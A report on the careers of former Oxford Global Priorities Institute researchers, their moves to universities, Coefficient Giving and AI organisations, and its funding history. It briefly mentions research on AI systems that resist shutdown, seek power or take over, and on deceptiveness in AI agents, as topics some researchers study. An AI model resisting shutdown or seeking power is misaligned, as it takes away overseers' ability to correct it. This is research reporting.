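# Where Global Priorities Institute researchers went: funders, AI organizations and universities

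## The institute, its kinds of members and the organizations they joined

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied how to do the most good with limited resources. It opened in January 2018 with philosophers and economists, added psychologists later, and closed at the end of July 2025. Several people once linked to it have since worked for a large funder of artificial intelligence (AI) safety projects, for AI companies, or for research groups that study where AI is heading. Their moves raise the question of whether GPI's influence lay in what it published or in whom it trained. This question is most pressing for AI priorities, meaning how much money, staff and attention go to AI, and to which AI problems.

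### What GPI studied and who ran it

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) did academic research on which problems should get resources first, judged impartially, a field called global priorities research. In its 2018–19 annual report, GPI framed the central question as what someone should do with a given amount of resources if her aim is to do the most good. Philosophers founded the institute, and it acknowledged in an early update that it had found the economics side harder to build (Global Priorities Institute, 2018).

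By 2019 GPI had settled on longtermism as its main focus, the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two of GPI's philosophers, defended a strong version. They argued that in a wide class of decisions, the option that looks best in advance is among the fairly small set of options with the best expected effects on the very long-run future. If so, a decision-maker can often ignore the nearer effects. A donor who accepts this has a reason to fund work that lowers the risk of human extinction, from AI or any other cause. The argument was circulating as a working paper by 2019 and appeared in an Oxford University Press volume in 2025.

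GPI's research on AI came later. Its working groups in 2018 studied longtermism, risk aversion, tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, the indirect effects of charity, coordination between donors, and economic growth. None was specifically about AI. In the publication list in the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI*, every dated paper under the headings for AI and for digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences) is from 2022 or later. Papers are published after they are first drafted, sometimes by years, so the work began earlier than the list suggests. Still, someone who left GPI in 2020 had probably learned more there about decision theory and the far future than about AI.

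Greaves directed GPI from 2017 to 2022, starting a year before the official opening because the founders were already at work. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, the assistant director for economics, then served as acting director until Eva Vivalt arrived on leave from the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt proposed more empirical economics, a larger network of outside economists and a move into psychology. On AI, the plan was only to look into whether GPI had anything useful to contribute. Vivalt later resigned, and Adam Bales, a philosopher who worked on AI risk, became acting director.

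GPI's own history gives the date of its closure but no reason. Part of the work has moved to the London School of Economics (LSE), where Andreas Mogensen, formerly GPI's director for external academic engagement, leads a new Global Priorities Research Group. LSE advertised two four-year postdoctoral posts in *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, with a deadline of 15 November 2026. The advertisement listed the ability to research the large-scale risks and opportunities of AI as desirable but not essential.

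### Who paid for it

The largest funder with published figures was Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name*, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it had begun as the partner of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had helped them give away more than $4 billion, and now wanted to advise many more donors. It said that its mission and its criteria for choosing causes had not changed. A researcher who joined Open Philanthropy and now works at Coefficient Giving has therefore not changed employers.

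Coefficient Giving says it began supporting AI safety in 2015, three years before GPI opened, so neither GPI's papers nor its people can have started that interest. At most, GPI changed how large the interest grew or which problems Coefficient Giving favoured.

Open Philanthropy's grants database has six entries for GPI, totaling about $17.6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* gives further details on the first grant. Two pages by its partner foundation, Good Ventures, both also titled *Global Priorities Institute*, cover the grants of February and October 2023.

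| Award date | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018, with an addition in August 2019 | $3,112,969 | £2,410,953 over five years |
| 2020 | $3,298,715 | General support |
| 2021 | $3,333,997 | £2,391,333 over four years |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | General support |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | £2,065,000 for operational costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | £2,395,000 in two grants, for operational costs |

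GPI planned to spend the first grant on three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visiting researchers and seminars. The funder put its grants to GPI up to 2021 in a category called "Other Areas" and the later ones under global catastrophic risks, a category that also covers its AI work.

The lack of entries after October 2023 is too little evidence to conclude that GPI closed because it ran out of money. Some of the grants ran for four or five years, and, as Vivalt noted on leaving, Coefficient Giving was not GPI's only funder. EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* puts the founding money at £2 million from Open Philanthropy and £2 million promised by two private philanthropists. By the end of 2019, GPI had counted £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from other private donors, so its best-known funder was the smaller source in those first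 years.

The charity Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) also gave GPI money. Its *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) mentions grants made to GPI "at times" but gives no amounts. Open Philanthropy routed its February 2023 grant through the same charity, so some of this money may have been Open Philanthropy's.

### Kinds of membership

Someone who "was at GPI" may have worked there full-time for four years or spent four weeks there in summer. Salaried researchers were people Oxford employed to do or direct GPI's research, from predoctoral fellows to the director. Associated researchers had a tie to GPI but no research job there.

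Predoctoral fellows were the most junior people on the payroll, with a first degree and an interest in doing a doctorate. The Global Priorities Institute's *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics* (2020) describes a full-time post of one or two years, split about equally between assisting a member of the Oxford faculty, independent research on GPI's agenda, and helping to plan the institute's work. About a third of the job could therefore have little to do with GPI's own questions. Longlisted candidates also had to answer a 20-minute oral questionnaire about their interest in global priorities research and in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most. GPI was choosing people who already cared about these subjects, so the jobs they took later would partly reflect a selection effect, since some of them would surely have ended up in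 similar jobs without GPI.

Postdoctoral fellows had finished a PhD or were about to, while senior research fellows had a longer record of research. According to the Global Priorities Institute's (GPI's) *Vacancies*, economists at either level could apply for two-year or four-year posts. They had no teaching load but had to spend at least half their time on projects on GPI's agenda. GPI offered philosophers four-year posts. It advertised its postdoctoral posts as a great way to launch an academic career, so a postdoc who went on to a funder or an AI research group was leaving that path. Senior research fellows did not always work at GPI full time, since MacAskill held that title while also directing a separate foundation.

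Parfit and Atkinson Scholars were doctoral students at Oxford, in philosophy and economics respectively. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI)'s *The Parfit Scholarship* lists the terms as fees and at least £19,000 a year for three years, plus the chance to work with GPI's researchers. For the Atkinson Scholarship, GPI paid for the first two years and Oxford's economics department paid for the rest. GPI made awards from 2019 to 2023, and its published rules allowed at most two a year across both subjects. The judges selected applicants partly for how much they might contribute to global priorities research over a whole career. Scholars could be around GPI for longer than many postdocs, but they spent the time on a thesis and had no duties to the institute.

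The title "Global Priorities Fellow" can be misleading on a CV because two programmes have used it. The Forethought Foundation, a separate body that MacAskill ran, offered the earlier one. PhilJobs' *The Global Priorities Fellowship* (2018) advertised it as part-time and remote, with £5,000 a year for students. GPI ran its own summer scheme, the Early Career Conference Programme, which in 2019 brought 14 young researchers to Oxford for up to about eight weeks, each to work closely with a GPI researcher. The two programmes later merged. The Global Priorities Institute's *The Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship* describes the combined programme as lasting four weeks, with a supervisor from GPI and a £5,000 stipend from the Forethought Foundation. GPI did not run the fellowship in 2024. Former Forethought fellows who had never attended the summer scheme could apply to the merged programme, so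 some people had been Global Priorities Fellows without working at GPI.

Visitors stayed for anything from a short period to a summer, and GPI had ten of the more senior kind in 2018–19. Even a brief visit could be valuable. In a testimonial in GPI's *Current job openings*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener said "countless hours of conversations" had led to more progress than weeks or months of solitary thinking would have. GPI chose that testimonial to attract applicants, and less satisfied visitors would not appear there.

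Affiliates had the loosest tie to GPI. Most were academics with permanent posts elsewhere, such as the Stanford economist Charles Jones, and GPI's staff lists don't include their hours or duties. An affiliation is good evidence that GPI and the affiliate knew and valued each other's work, but not that GPI trained the affiliate.

People also moved between these categories. *David Thorstad CV* lists a visiting fellowship in summer 2019, a postdoctoral post from July 2020 to August 2023, and then a professorship at Vanderbilt University. The early-2025 version of the Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* lists Thorstad as a senior research affiliate. The June 2022 version lists Philip Trammell twice, as an affiliate and as an Atkinson Scholar, and Elliott Thornley as a Parfit Scholar. Thornley had become a postdoctoral fellow by 2025. Adding up the entries on such lists would inflate any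 total, so it is safer to count each person once, under the closest tie that person ever had.

GPI shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, and for years with the Future of Humanity Institute, another Oxford centre, which studied threats to humanity's survival. A GPI fellow may therefore have met a future employer through one of these organizations rather than through GPI.

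### Two organizations called Forethought

The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research existed from 2018 to 2024, the dates MacAskill gives in *Nonprofits* for his time as its director. EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* describes it as a part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that worked closely with GPI. The foundation promoted academic research, largely on the long-run future, and paid for fellowships.

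Forethought, as distinct from the Forethought Foundation, is a research nonprofit that started in mid-2024. It works on AI macrostrategy, the study of the large-scale choices society faces as AI becomes very capable. It named Max Dalton, MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar as its cofounders and apologized for the confusion over its name, explaining that they had considered about 500 names without finding one they preferred. The new team used the old foundation to get its operations going, and MacAskill was part of both, but the staff and the subject changed. "Forethought fellow" on a 2020 CV means a student with a stipend, whereas a research fellow on the team page in Forethought's *About us* is someone whose job is to think about AI.

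GPI still listed MacAskill as a senior research fellow in early 2025, months after Forethought had started, so he belonged to both for about a year.

Other members went to universities, and some visitors and affiliates went to frontier AI companies. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models.

### Two routes to influence

GPI could have affected AI priorities in two ways. People could have taken skills, judgement and contacts from the institute into jobs with authority, where they decided on grants, for example, or chose what a research team worked on. Its papers could also have changed the minds of readers who never met the authors.

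The two routes need different evidence. For the first, a former member must have used the authority of an important post in a way that bears on AI, and time at GPI must have made some difference to that choice or to getting the job. Holding the post is not enough. GPI could have attracted people who would have got the same jobs and made the same choices anyway, which would meet the first condition but not the second. For the second route, the best evidence is a decision-maker with no personal tie to GPI who credits one of its arguments.

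Researchers' moves to other organizations are also easier to trace than their papers' influence on readers. Employers publish staff lists, and people post their jobs on their own websites. Readers who change their minds because of a paper usually tell nobody, and may have forgotten the paper a year later. Any search of public records will find more evidence of job moves than of papers' influence, even if the two mattered equally.

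The influence of a GPI paper's argument is hard to separate from the influence of personal acquaintance, especially at Coefficient Giving. Nick Beckstead, who investigated its first grant to GPI, also wrote a paper with GPI's Teruji Thomas on how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at the funder, was on GPI's board of advisors in June 2022. Both knew GPI researchers, so if a GPI paper influenced either of them, public records could not easily show whether the argument or the acquaintance was responsible.

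## Staff lists: how many researchers went where

The simplest way to find out where researchers from the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) went is to look up the present job of each person named on its staff page. Two versions of the page are far enough apart to be useful. The earlier one is an archive copy from 23 June 2022, Hilary Greaves's last year as director. The later one is undated, but copies survive from February and September 2025, before and after the institute closed. Each version names 16 salaried researchers, and seven people are on both, so there are 25 people to trace.

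The count leaves out operations staff, advisers, affiliates and scholarship holders. Nine of the 16 researchers on the 2022 list had left the research staff by the second list, and nine others had joined. The table sorts all 25 researchers by main post, using the latest evidence up to late November 2026.

| Main post | People | Who | Lowest share of 25 | Highest share of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
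| University | 12 | Alexandrie, Barrett, Ghersengorin, Greaves, Mogensen, Saad, Tarsney, Thomas, Thornley, Thorstad, Wilkinson, Williamson | 48% | 84% |
| Funder | 2 | O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, Tereick | 8% | 44% |
| AI research group | 1 | MacAskill | 4% | 40% |
| Frontier AI company | 1 | Bales | 4% | 40% |
| Other | 0 | None known | 0% | 36% |
| Not traced | 2 | Francis, Fryxell | | |
| Not looked up | 7 | Carey, Caviola, Chen, Lee, Mota Freitas, Salu, Siegmann | | |

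Each category's share is lowest if none of the nine people in the last two rows belong in it, and highest if all nine do. Only one category could reach its highest share, because all nine people would have to belong in it.

The people in those two rows have no known later post, but for different reasons. Searches for the philosopher Tomi Francis and the economist Loren Fryxell found none. The Oxford Department of Economics still described Fryxell as a fellow of GPI on a page copied in May 2026, ten months after GPI closed, so the page is probably out of date. Nobody searched for the other seven when compiling these figures, and their careers may be easy to trace.

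The upper limits are therefore only arithmetic maximums, and some are hard to believe. The funder share could be 44% only if all nine had joined funders, but six of them were predoctoral fellows, most of them probably bound for a doctorate. Five of those six were economists. If those five all went on to universities, as GPI's placement record suggests many of its fellows did, the university share would be at least 68% and the funder share at most 24%.

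Known destinations also differed between philosophers and economists, the two main disciplines. Thirteen of the 25 were philosophers. Ten of those are at universities, one is untraced, and two made the only known moves to AI organizations, one to a research group and one to a company. The university share for philosophers is therefore between 77% and 85%, one of the firmest figures in this count. Of the ten economists, two are known to be at universities, two joined Coefficient Giving (the only known moves to a funder), and six are unclassified.

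### The academics

Three of the twelve academics stayed at Oxford. Greaves gave up the directorship in 2022 but kept her professorship. *Hilary Greaves' home page* also lists a visiting professorship at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm for 2022–23. In June 2026, almost a year after GPI closed, the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Departmental Lecturers and Postdoctoral Researchers* still listed Teruji Thomas and Bradford Saad as senior research fellows. It also listed Andreas Mogensen, who now leads the successor group at LSE. He may hold both posts or may have moved since then, but he counts as an academic either way.

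Christian Tarsney, GPI's assistant director for philosophy in 2022, worked at GPI from September 2018 to September 2022 and then at the Population Wellbeing Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin until July 2025, according to his CV (Tarsney 2025). He became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto in August 2025. GPI's 2025 staff page lists him at Texas, which was correct when the page first appeared but out of date by the September copy.

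Two postdoctoral fellows from the 2022 list, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, became assistant professors at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. Barrett's post is in philosophy and political science. He and Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves, so at least one large GPI project continued after they left its staff. The latest evidence of where Barrett and Greaves work is GPI's own 2025 page, which would not show any later move.

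Timothy Williamson is also an assistant professor, according to Columbia University's *Timothy Luke Williamson*, and works mainly on decision theory, the study of what it means to choose rationally. Wilkinson's personal website lists him as a lecturer at the University of Western Australia. The economist Alexis Ghersengorin was a postdoc in Oxford from 2023 to 2025, then spent time at the University of Bonn. In *Alexis Ghersengorin*, he announced an assistant professorship at CY Cergy, near Paris, starting in September 2025, and EconPapers' *Details about Alexis Ghersengorin* still listed Cergy as his workplace in November 2026. The philosopher Elliott Thornley is a postdoc at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Gustav Alexandrie, a predoctoral fellow in 2022, is at the University of Zurich.

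GPI had advertised its postdoctoral posts as a way to launch an academic career, and at least half of the ten postdoctoral fellows named on one or both staff lists have gone on to one. Five now have lectureships or assistant professorships (Barrett, Ghersengorin, Thorstad, Wilkinson and Williamson), and Thornley has another postdoc. Of the remaining four, one joined a funder, one joined an AI company and two are untraced.

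### Who works on AI

An employer's name is a poor guide to what someone works on, especially in a university. At least three of the twelve academics (Tarsney, Thornley and Saad) now do a large part of their research on AI. The University of Toronto's *Christian Tarsney* lists philosophy of AI among his three main research interests. The Foresight Institute's *Christian Tarsney* describes an interest in how to define deceptiveness, power-seeking and "corrigibility" (roughly, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off) in artificial agents. Thornley studies how to train AI systems that will not resist being shut down, and Saad works on digital minds. Including MacAskill and Bales, at least five of the 25 researchers (20%) work largely on AI, although only two (8%) work for AI organizations.

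More of them have written about AI without making it their main subject. The *History of GPI*, published by the Global Priorities Institute, lists a 2024 paper by Greaves and four co-authors on how societies could adapt to advanced AI, and another from that year by Ghersengorin, Eric Chen and a third economist on delegating decisions to AI. Mogensen has written on the "fading qualia" argument, a thought experiment in which chips gradually replace a brain's neurons. Many philosophers take it as a reason to think that machines could be conscious. These papers were written while their authors were at GPI or affiliated with it, so they are better evidence of what GPI worked on near the end than of where its people went next. Wilkinson and Williamson describe their research without mentioning AI.

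Adam Bales is the only salaried researcher in the count known to have joined a frontier AI company. He was a postdoctoral fellow in 2022 and the last acting director. In June 2026, PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, listed his affiliation as Google DeepMind. The publications on his profile from 2014 to 2022 are about decision theory and supererogation, meaning acts that go beyond what duty requires. He then turned to AI with *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, which GPI's list dates to 2023. It examines a simple argument that advanced AI systems will act as if they were maximizing expected utility, because others could exploit any system that did not. Bales concluded that the argument fails, but in an informative way. His later papers are about AI takeover, other routes to catastrophe, and whether it would be wrong to design AI systems as willing servants.

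Bales turned to AI while at GPI and then went to work for Google DeepMind, as one would expect if the institute influenced AI through its people. But many philosophers became interested in AI in those years, and someone with Bales's background in decision theory might have done so anywhere. There is also little sign so far that Bales has a say over what Google DeepMind builds or spends. In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) argue that if people come to disagree deeply about whether AI systems are conscious, public deliberation could still help them agree on policies, or at least reach compromises that give every side something. The Digital Minds Newsletter highlighted the paper in *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, but the paper contributes to a debate and isn't evidence of authority within the company.

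### Thorstad's case against prioritizing existential risk

Thorstad's career fits poorly with any theory that GPI trained people to argue for spending on AI risk. He came to GPI in 2020 straight from a doctorate at Harvard. MINT Lab's *David Thorstad* lists his research areas as bounded rationality (how people with limited time and information should think), global priorities research and the ethics of emerging technologies. He has published criticism of arguments for prioritizing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster).

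*High Risk, Low Reward*, which came out in 2023, uses a small model to make the point. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future, given that humanity gets through the present century, is then

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

Suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on r. A higher risk gives the project more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future that the project saves, and the two effects balance exactly. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than the astronomical figures the usual argument depends on.

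The model's challenge to the usual argument fails if the risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level, because surviving this century would then open up an enormous future. Thorstad accepts this, but replies that people who think the present danger is great need a reason to expect such a steep and lasting fall. The disagreement therefore depends on how risk will change over time, which the size of the present danger cannot settle.

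Two of his other papers are directly about AI. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpass humans. *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) challenges mathematical results that some researchers use to argue that advanced AI systems will tend to seek power. GPI included the second paper in its working paper series and kept Thorstad as an affiliate after he left. Alexandrie and Maya Eden, an economist affiliated with GPI, also raised doubts, arguing that in standard population models reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective.

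What researchers argue matters as much to their influence as the subject they write about. A count of former GPI researchers who write about AI would include Thorstad, but a funder persuaded by his papers would probably give less to AI risk.

### Placements from the predoctoral programme

GPI published a separate record for its predoctoral programme in economics. The Global Priorities Institute says that it placed alumni at 14 institutions or departments, counting repeats:

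- In the United States: Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Chicago (two people), Georgetown, Columbia, MIT and MIT Sloan, which is MIT's business school.
- In Europe: Oxford, LSE (two people), the Toulouse School of Economics and Zurich.

This is a strong record for a small programme. GPI gives no names or dates and doesn't say what the places were for, but most were presumably for doctoral study. Gustav Alexandrie's entry in IDEAS, an index of economics research, puts him in Zurich's economics department, so he is probably the last person on the list.

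A placement record is biased, though, because it lists only the people the institute placed. It might omit fellows who went straight to a funder or an AI company, or who gave up economics. It also includes only each person's first destination. An economics doctorate takes about five years, so most fellows who started one in 2022 or later will not have finished, and they have yet to choose between a university, a funder and an AI company.

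### How the share changes with the people counted

Two of the 25, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Benjamin Tereick, are known to have joined Coefficient Giving. That is 8%, but other reasonable definitions of "GPI's researchers" give different figures.

Including scholarship holders changes the count most. The two lists name eight, of whom Thornley is already counted as a postdoc. Adding the other seven brings the total to 32 people, at least three of whom joined Coefficient Giving, including Emily Oehlsen, an Atkinson Scholar in 2022. The highest shares below treat the remaining six scholars as unknown, along with everyone not traced or not looked up.

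| People counted | Number | Known to have joined Coefficient Giving | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the 2022 list | 16 | 2 | 13% | 31% |
| Researchers on the 2025 list | 16 | 0 | 0% | 44% |
| Researchers on either list | 25 | 2 | 8% | 44% |
| The same, without predoctoral fellows | 18 | 2 | 11% | 28% |
| Researchers on either list, plus scholarship holders | 32 | 3 | 9% | 56% |

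Using only the 2022 list, one researcher in eight went to the funder, while using only the 2025 list, nobody did. Leaving out the nine unclassified people also gives one in eight (two out of 16), but this assumes that they went to the same places as everyone else, which is unlikely because so many of them were predoctoral fellows. The lists also include another twelve affiliates, most of them professors with permanent jobs elsewhere. Adding them to the 16 would lower the share to 7%, but only because more people would be counted.

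The row of 18 is probably the most useful, because it covers people who held a research post at postdoctoral level or above and only three of them are unclassified. Between 61% and 78% of them are at universities. Four (22%) are known to have gone to a funder, an AI research group or an AI company, and the share could be as high as 39%.

The share of researchers who went to the funder or to AI organizations also depends on whether staying put counts as a destination. Greaves, Saad and Thomas never left Oxford. Thirteen of the 25 are known to have gone elsewhere, if Mogensen counts as having moved to LSE. Four people went to the funder or to AI organizations, which is 31% of those thirteen but 16% of the full 25. Someone could therefore make GPI look like a feeder for the AI world or like an ordinary university institute by choosing which percentage to cite.

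These percentages are based on so few people that one more move to Coefficient Giving would raise its share of the 25 from 8% to 12%. The percentages also count a predoctoral fellow who stayed for a year the same as a director who stayed for five, and a new lecturer the same as someone who advises on large grants. Even if most former researchers are at universities, most of the group's influence on AI could come from the few who are not. Coefficient Giving also funds many other causes, so not every job there is about AI.

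### People and jobs missing from the lists

The first list dates from June 2022, more than four years after GPI opened, so the lists omit anyone who left before then and anyone who both joined and left between the two dates. The lists name six predoctoral fellows in economics, but the placement record shows 14 placements. If each placement was a different person, at least eight fellows are on neither list, and GPI employed at least 33 researchers in all. Thomas Houlden, who is on neither list, may be one of the eight. The Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Thomas Houlden* describes him as a GPI predoctoral fellow with a 2021 degree in philosophy and economics.

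More senior people are also missing from both lists' research teams. GPI's publication list marks staff with an asterisk, and five people marked this way are in neither team: Butlin, Campos-Martins, Toma, Vivalt and Wang. The asterisk is an imperfect guide, because it also appears on one paper by Julian Jamison, whom both lists give as an affiliate. Eva Vivalt was certainly on the staff, since she directed the institute, but she was still an affiliate in 2022 and had left by 2025. Mattie Toma is on the 2025 list as an affiliate with a post at Warwick Business School.

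Patrick Butlin is probably the most important omission for AI. He co-wrote a paper on principles for responsible research into AI consciousness, as well as *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* argues for preparing for AI systems whose interests might matter morally. Leaving him out may understate the share of GPI's staff who went on to work on AI. Leaving out the missing predoctoral fellows may overstate it, since at least eight of them went first to universities.

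Counting one main post per person also leaves out second jobs, such as MacAskill's overlapping posts at GPI and Forethought, and looser ties. Thornley's main post is at MIT and MacAskill's is at Forethought, an AI research group, but Forethought's *Elliott Thornley* lists an article they wrote together on risk-averse AI systems, dated June 2026, a year after GPI closed.

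## Career histories: moves into grantmaking

The three people from GPI's lists who went to work for Coefficient Giving have each had some influence over AI-related funding. Staff there investigate and recommend grants, but most of the money comes from Good Ventures. In June 2025, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, said on its team page that its work was the primary basis for the foundation's grant decisions, and that Cari Tuna, the foundation's chair, helped set Open Philanthropy's strategy. When Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, it stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff. A grantmaker can therefore have a lot of influence over which projects are funded within an area, but has less over whether the area gets a budget at all.

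Even junior grantmakers handle large sums. Coefficient Giving wrote in a spring 2026 hiring notice that each grantmaker working on global catastrophic risks is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average.

### Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan

Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had the closest tie to GPI of the three. An economist with a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania, he was GPI's assistant director for economics from 2018 to 2022 and then its acting director. Coefficient Giving's *Rossa O’Keeffe-O’Donovan* gives 2022 as the year he joined the funder, but he dates his acting directorship to 2022–2023, so the dates of his departure seem to conflict.

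Both accounts can be right. The Global Priorities Institute still named Greaves as director in late June 2022, so he probably took over in the second half of that year. If he started at Open Philanthropy before the year ended, he held both jobs for a while. He may instead have accepted the job in 2022 and started once GPI had a new director, in which case his employer's date is slightly too early. An overlap would matter because Open Philanthropy awarded GPI a grant in February 2023. No public information connects him with that grant, and his new job was in global health, while the grant came from Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks.

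He joined the funder as lead researcher on cause prioritization, which means comparing problems to find the ones where a funder's money would do the most good. The job applied GPI's central question to grantmaking. His team looked for causes in global health and wellbeing, so he may have drawn on what he learned at GPI, but his first few years at the funder were not spent on AI.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan changed fields about three years after he joined. A biography still on Open Philanthropy's website in September 2025 describes him as leading the prioritization team, but by that autumn an Open Philanthropy newsletter was calling Deena Mousa the team's lead researcher. She had been the team's interim lead before moving to her present job, according to VoxDev's *Deena Mousa*. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan is now a programme director for technical AI safety, and his employer describes the move as recent. He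 may not have had that title until well into 2026, since a copy of the AI fund's page that Longterm Wiki stored that March doesn't list him among the four programme leads.

Technical AI safety is research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and how to detect and contain them when they don't. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the funder's giving in this area rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Early in 2025, the team had concluded that the field no longer lacked useful lines of research and was mainly short of money and people. It published a detailed call for proposals and changed how it approved grants to move faster. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported a single grant of $36 million to Redwood Research, an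 AI safety organization, in November 2025.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan was working on global health for most or all of 2025, so he can hardly have caused that growth. He also doesn't run the area alone now. Coefficient Giving's *Peter Favaloro* gives Favaloro the same title and describes him as the programme's leader. Other staff also make technical grants, including Jake Mendel, a programme officer whom MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes as a former research scientist at the safety group Apollo Research. No public grant is known to be O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's own choice, so there is little evidence for judging his work in the job.

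Favaloro also trained in economics, with a master's degree from LSE and research on public goods, and he also worked on cause prioritization at the funder before moving to AI safety. His biography mentions no time at GPI, so an economist could evidently move from prioritization to technical AI safety without having worked there. The skill both men brought to the job was probably the general one of comparing uses of money, which people could learn at GPI or several other places.

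### Benjamin Tereick

On his research site, Benjamin Tereick describes doctoral work on crowdsourcing and combining many people's judgements. According to Coefficient Giving's *Benjamin Tereick*, he was a postdoctoral fellow at GPI, where he studied how to reward and combine forecasts about the long-term future and catastrophes. In August 2023 he left academia to lead Open Philanthropy's grants for forecasting.

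The rewards are a real difficulty. The usual way to get honest forecasts is to charge a penalty that depends on what happens. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, and the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = p, so the forecaster does best by being honest. If the event is human extinction, though, nobody will be left to collect the first penalty. Only the second term remains, and the forecaster does best by reporting zero, whatever they believe. Forecasts about the year 2200 have a duller version of the same problem, since the forecaster will be dead before anyone can check them. Anyone who wants a trustworthy estimate of the risk from AI has to find a way around this.

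Before Open Philanthropy hired Tereick, its grantmakers had often made predictions about their grants since the organization began, and it had already funded the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute (Tereick, 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). Luke Muehlhauser's AI governance team had managed those grants. In January 2024, forecasting became a separate programme with two full-time staff, Tereick and Javier Prieto from Muehlhauser's team, who were also responsible for the staff's internal predictions. Tereick wrote that they did not yet know which kinds of project were most promising and would probably try several, so he had an unusual amount of room to set the direction of a small programme. It gave roughly $16 million in 2025, about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy spent on technical AI safety.

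Some of that money funded work close to his own at GPI. Coefficient Giving says the programme supported research on forecasting methods, including ways to make forecasts more accurate on questions that are hard to measure. The programme also funded forecasting tournaments and projects to get decision-makers to use forecasts, particularly about global catastrophic risks. Other grants had less to do with GPI's subjects, such as one to FutureSearch for research on generating forecasting questions automatically (Open Philanthropy, 2025). In December 2025, Coefficient Giving called for projects that use AI to improve forecasting and decision-making.

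Tereick is the clearest case of someone taking a GPI research topic into a grantmaking job, though he was interested in combining judgements before he arrived. GPI seems to have added its application to catastrophes and the far future.

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, ending a separate programme that had lasted a little over two years. It moved the most important forecasting grants to other funds, including its main AI fund, and gave no reason on the fund's page. Tereick's biography still describes him as the fund's leader, so it is unclear what he decides now. Forecasting projects may now have to compete directly with other AI grants, and different people may choose between them.

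### Emily Oehlsen

Emily Oehlsen has far more authority over AI funding than the other two, but the weakest tie to GPI. She was an Atkinson Scholar, and GPI still listed her as one in June 2022. VoxDev's *Emily Oehlsen* dates her arrival at Open Philanthropy to April 2021, more than a year earlier.

The two dates are consistent if she finished her doctorate while working. Open Philanthropy listed a master's as her highest Oxford degree in 2024 and a doctorate by June 2025. GPI may also have been slow to update its page. Either way, she had already moved to a funder by the time of the 2022 list, which makes her look like a scholar who moved later.

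While Oehlsen was still a doctoral student, Oxford University Business Economics Programme's *Emily Oehlsen* described her as having previously worked at DeepMind, Uber and the consultancy TGG Group. GPI therefore did not introduce her to AI, though it could have affected her views on the subject.

At Open Philanthropy she first investigated new causes and helped run the Regranting Challenge, which gives other funders money to pass on. Berger recalls in his letter that she joined without managing anyone and quickly took on a much larger role. She later led the global health and wellbeing side, overseeing more than $900 million in funding. By June 2025 she had moved to global catastrophic risks, and she is now president. Coefficient Giving's *Emily Oehlsen* credits her with leading its work on AI and biosecurity and with having managed teams that allocated over $2 billion in all, but doesn't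 mention GPI. When her employer put her in charge of catastrophic risks, it had four years of her work to judge her by, so a scholarship would have counted for little.

Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks in 2026, roughly half of the $2 billion total that Smith reported it was on track to give. Oehlsen shares the decisions with several other people. Besides Favaloro, the programme leads in March 2026 were Muehlhauser for AI governance and policy, Claire Zabel for projects that assume very capable AI will arrive soon, and Eli Rose for building the field. Oehlsen works with George Rosenfeld on the executive team for catastrophic risks, Berger is above her as chief executive, and Good Ventures can refuse to pay. She probably spends more time deciding how to divide money and staff between programmes than choosing individual grants.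 Those decisions are also the hardest to see from outside, because published grants seldom show the president's part in a team's choices.

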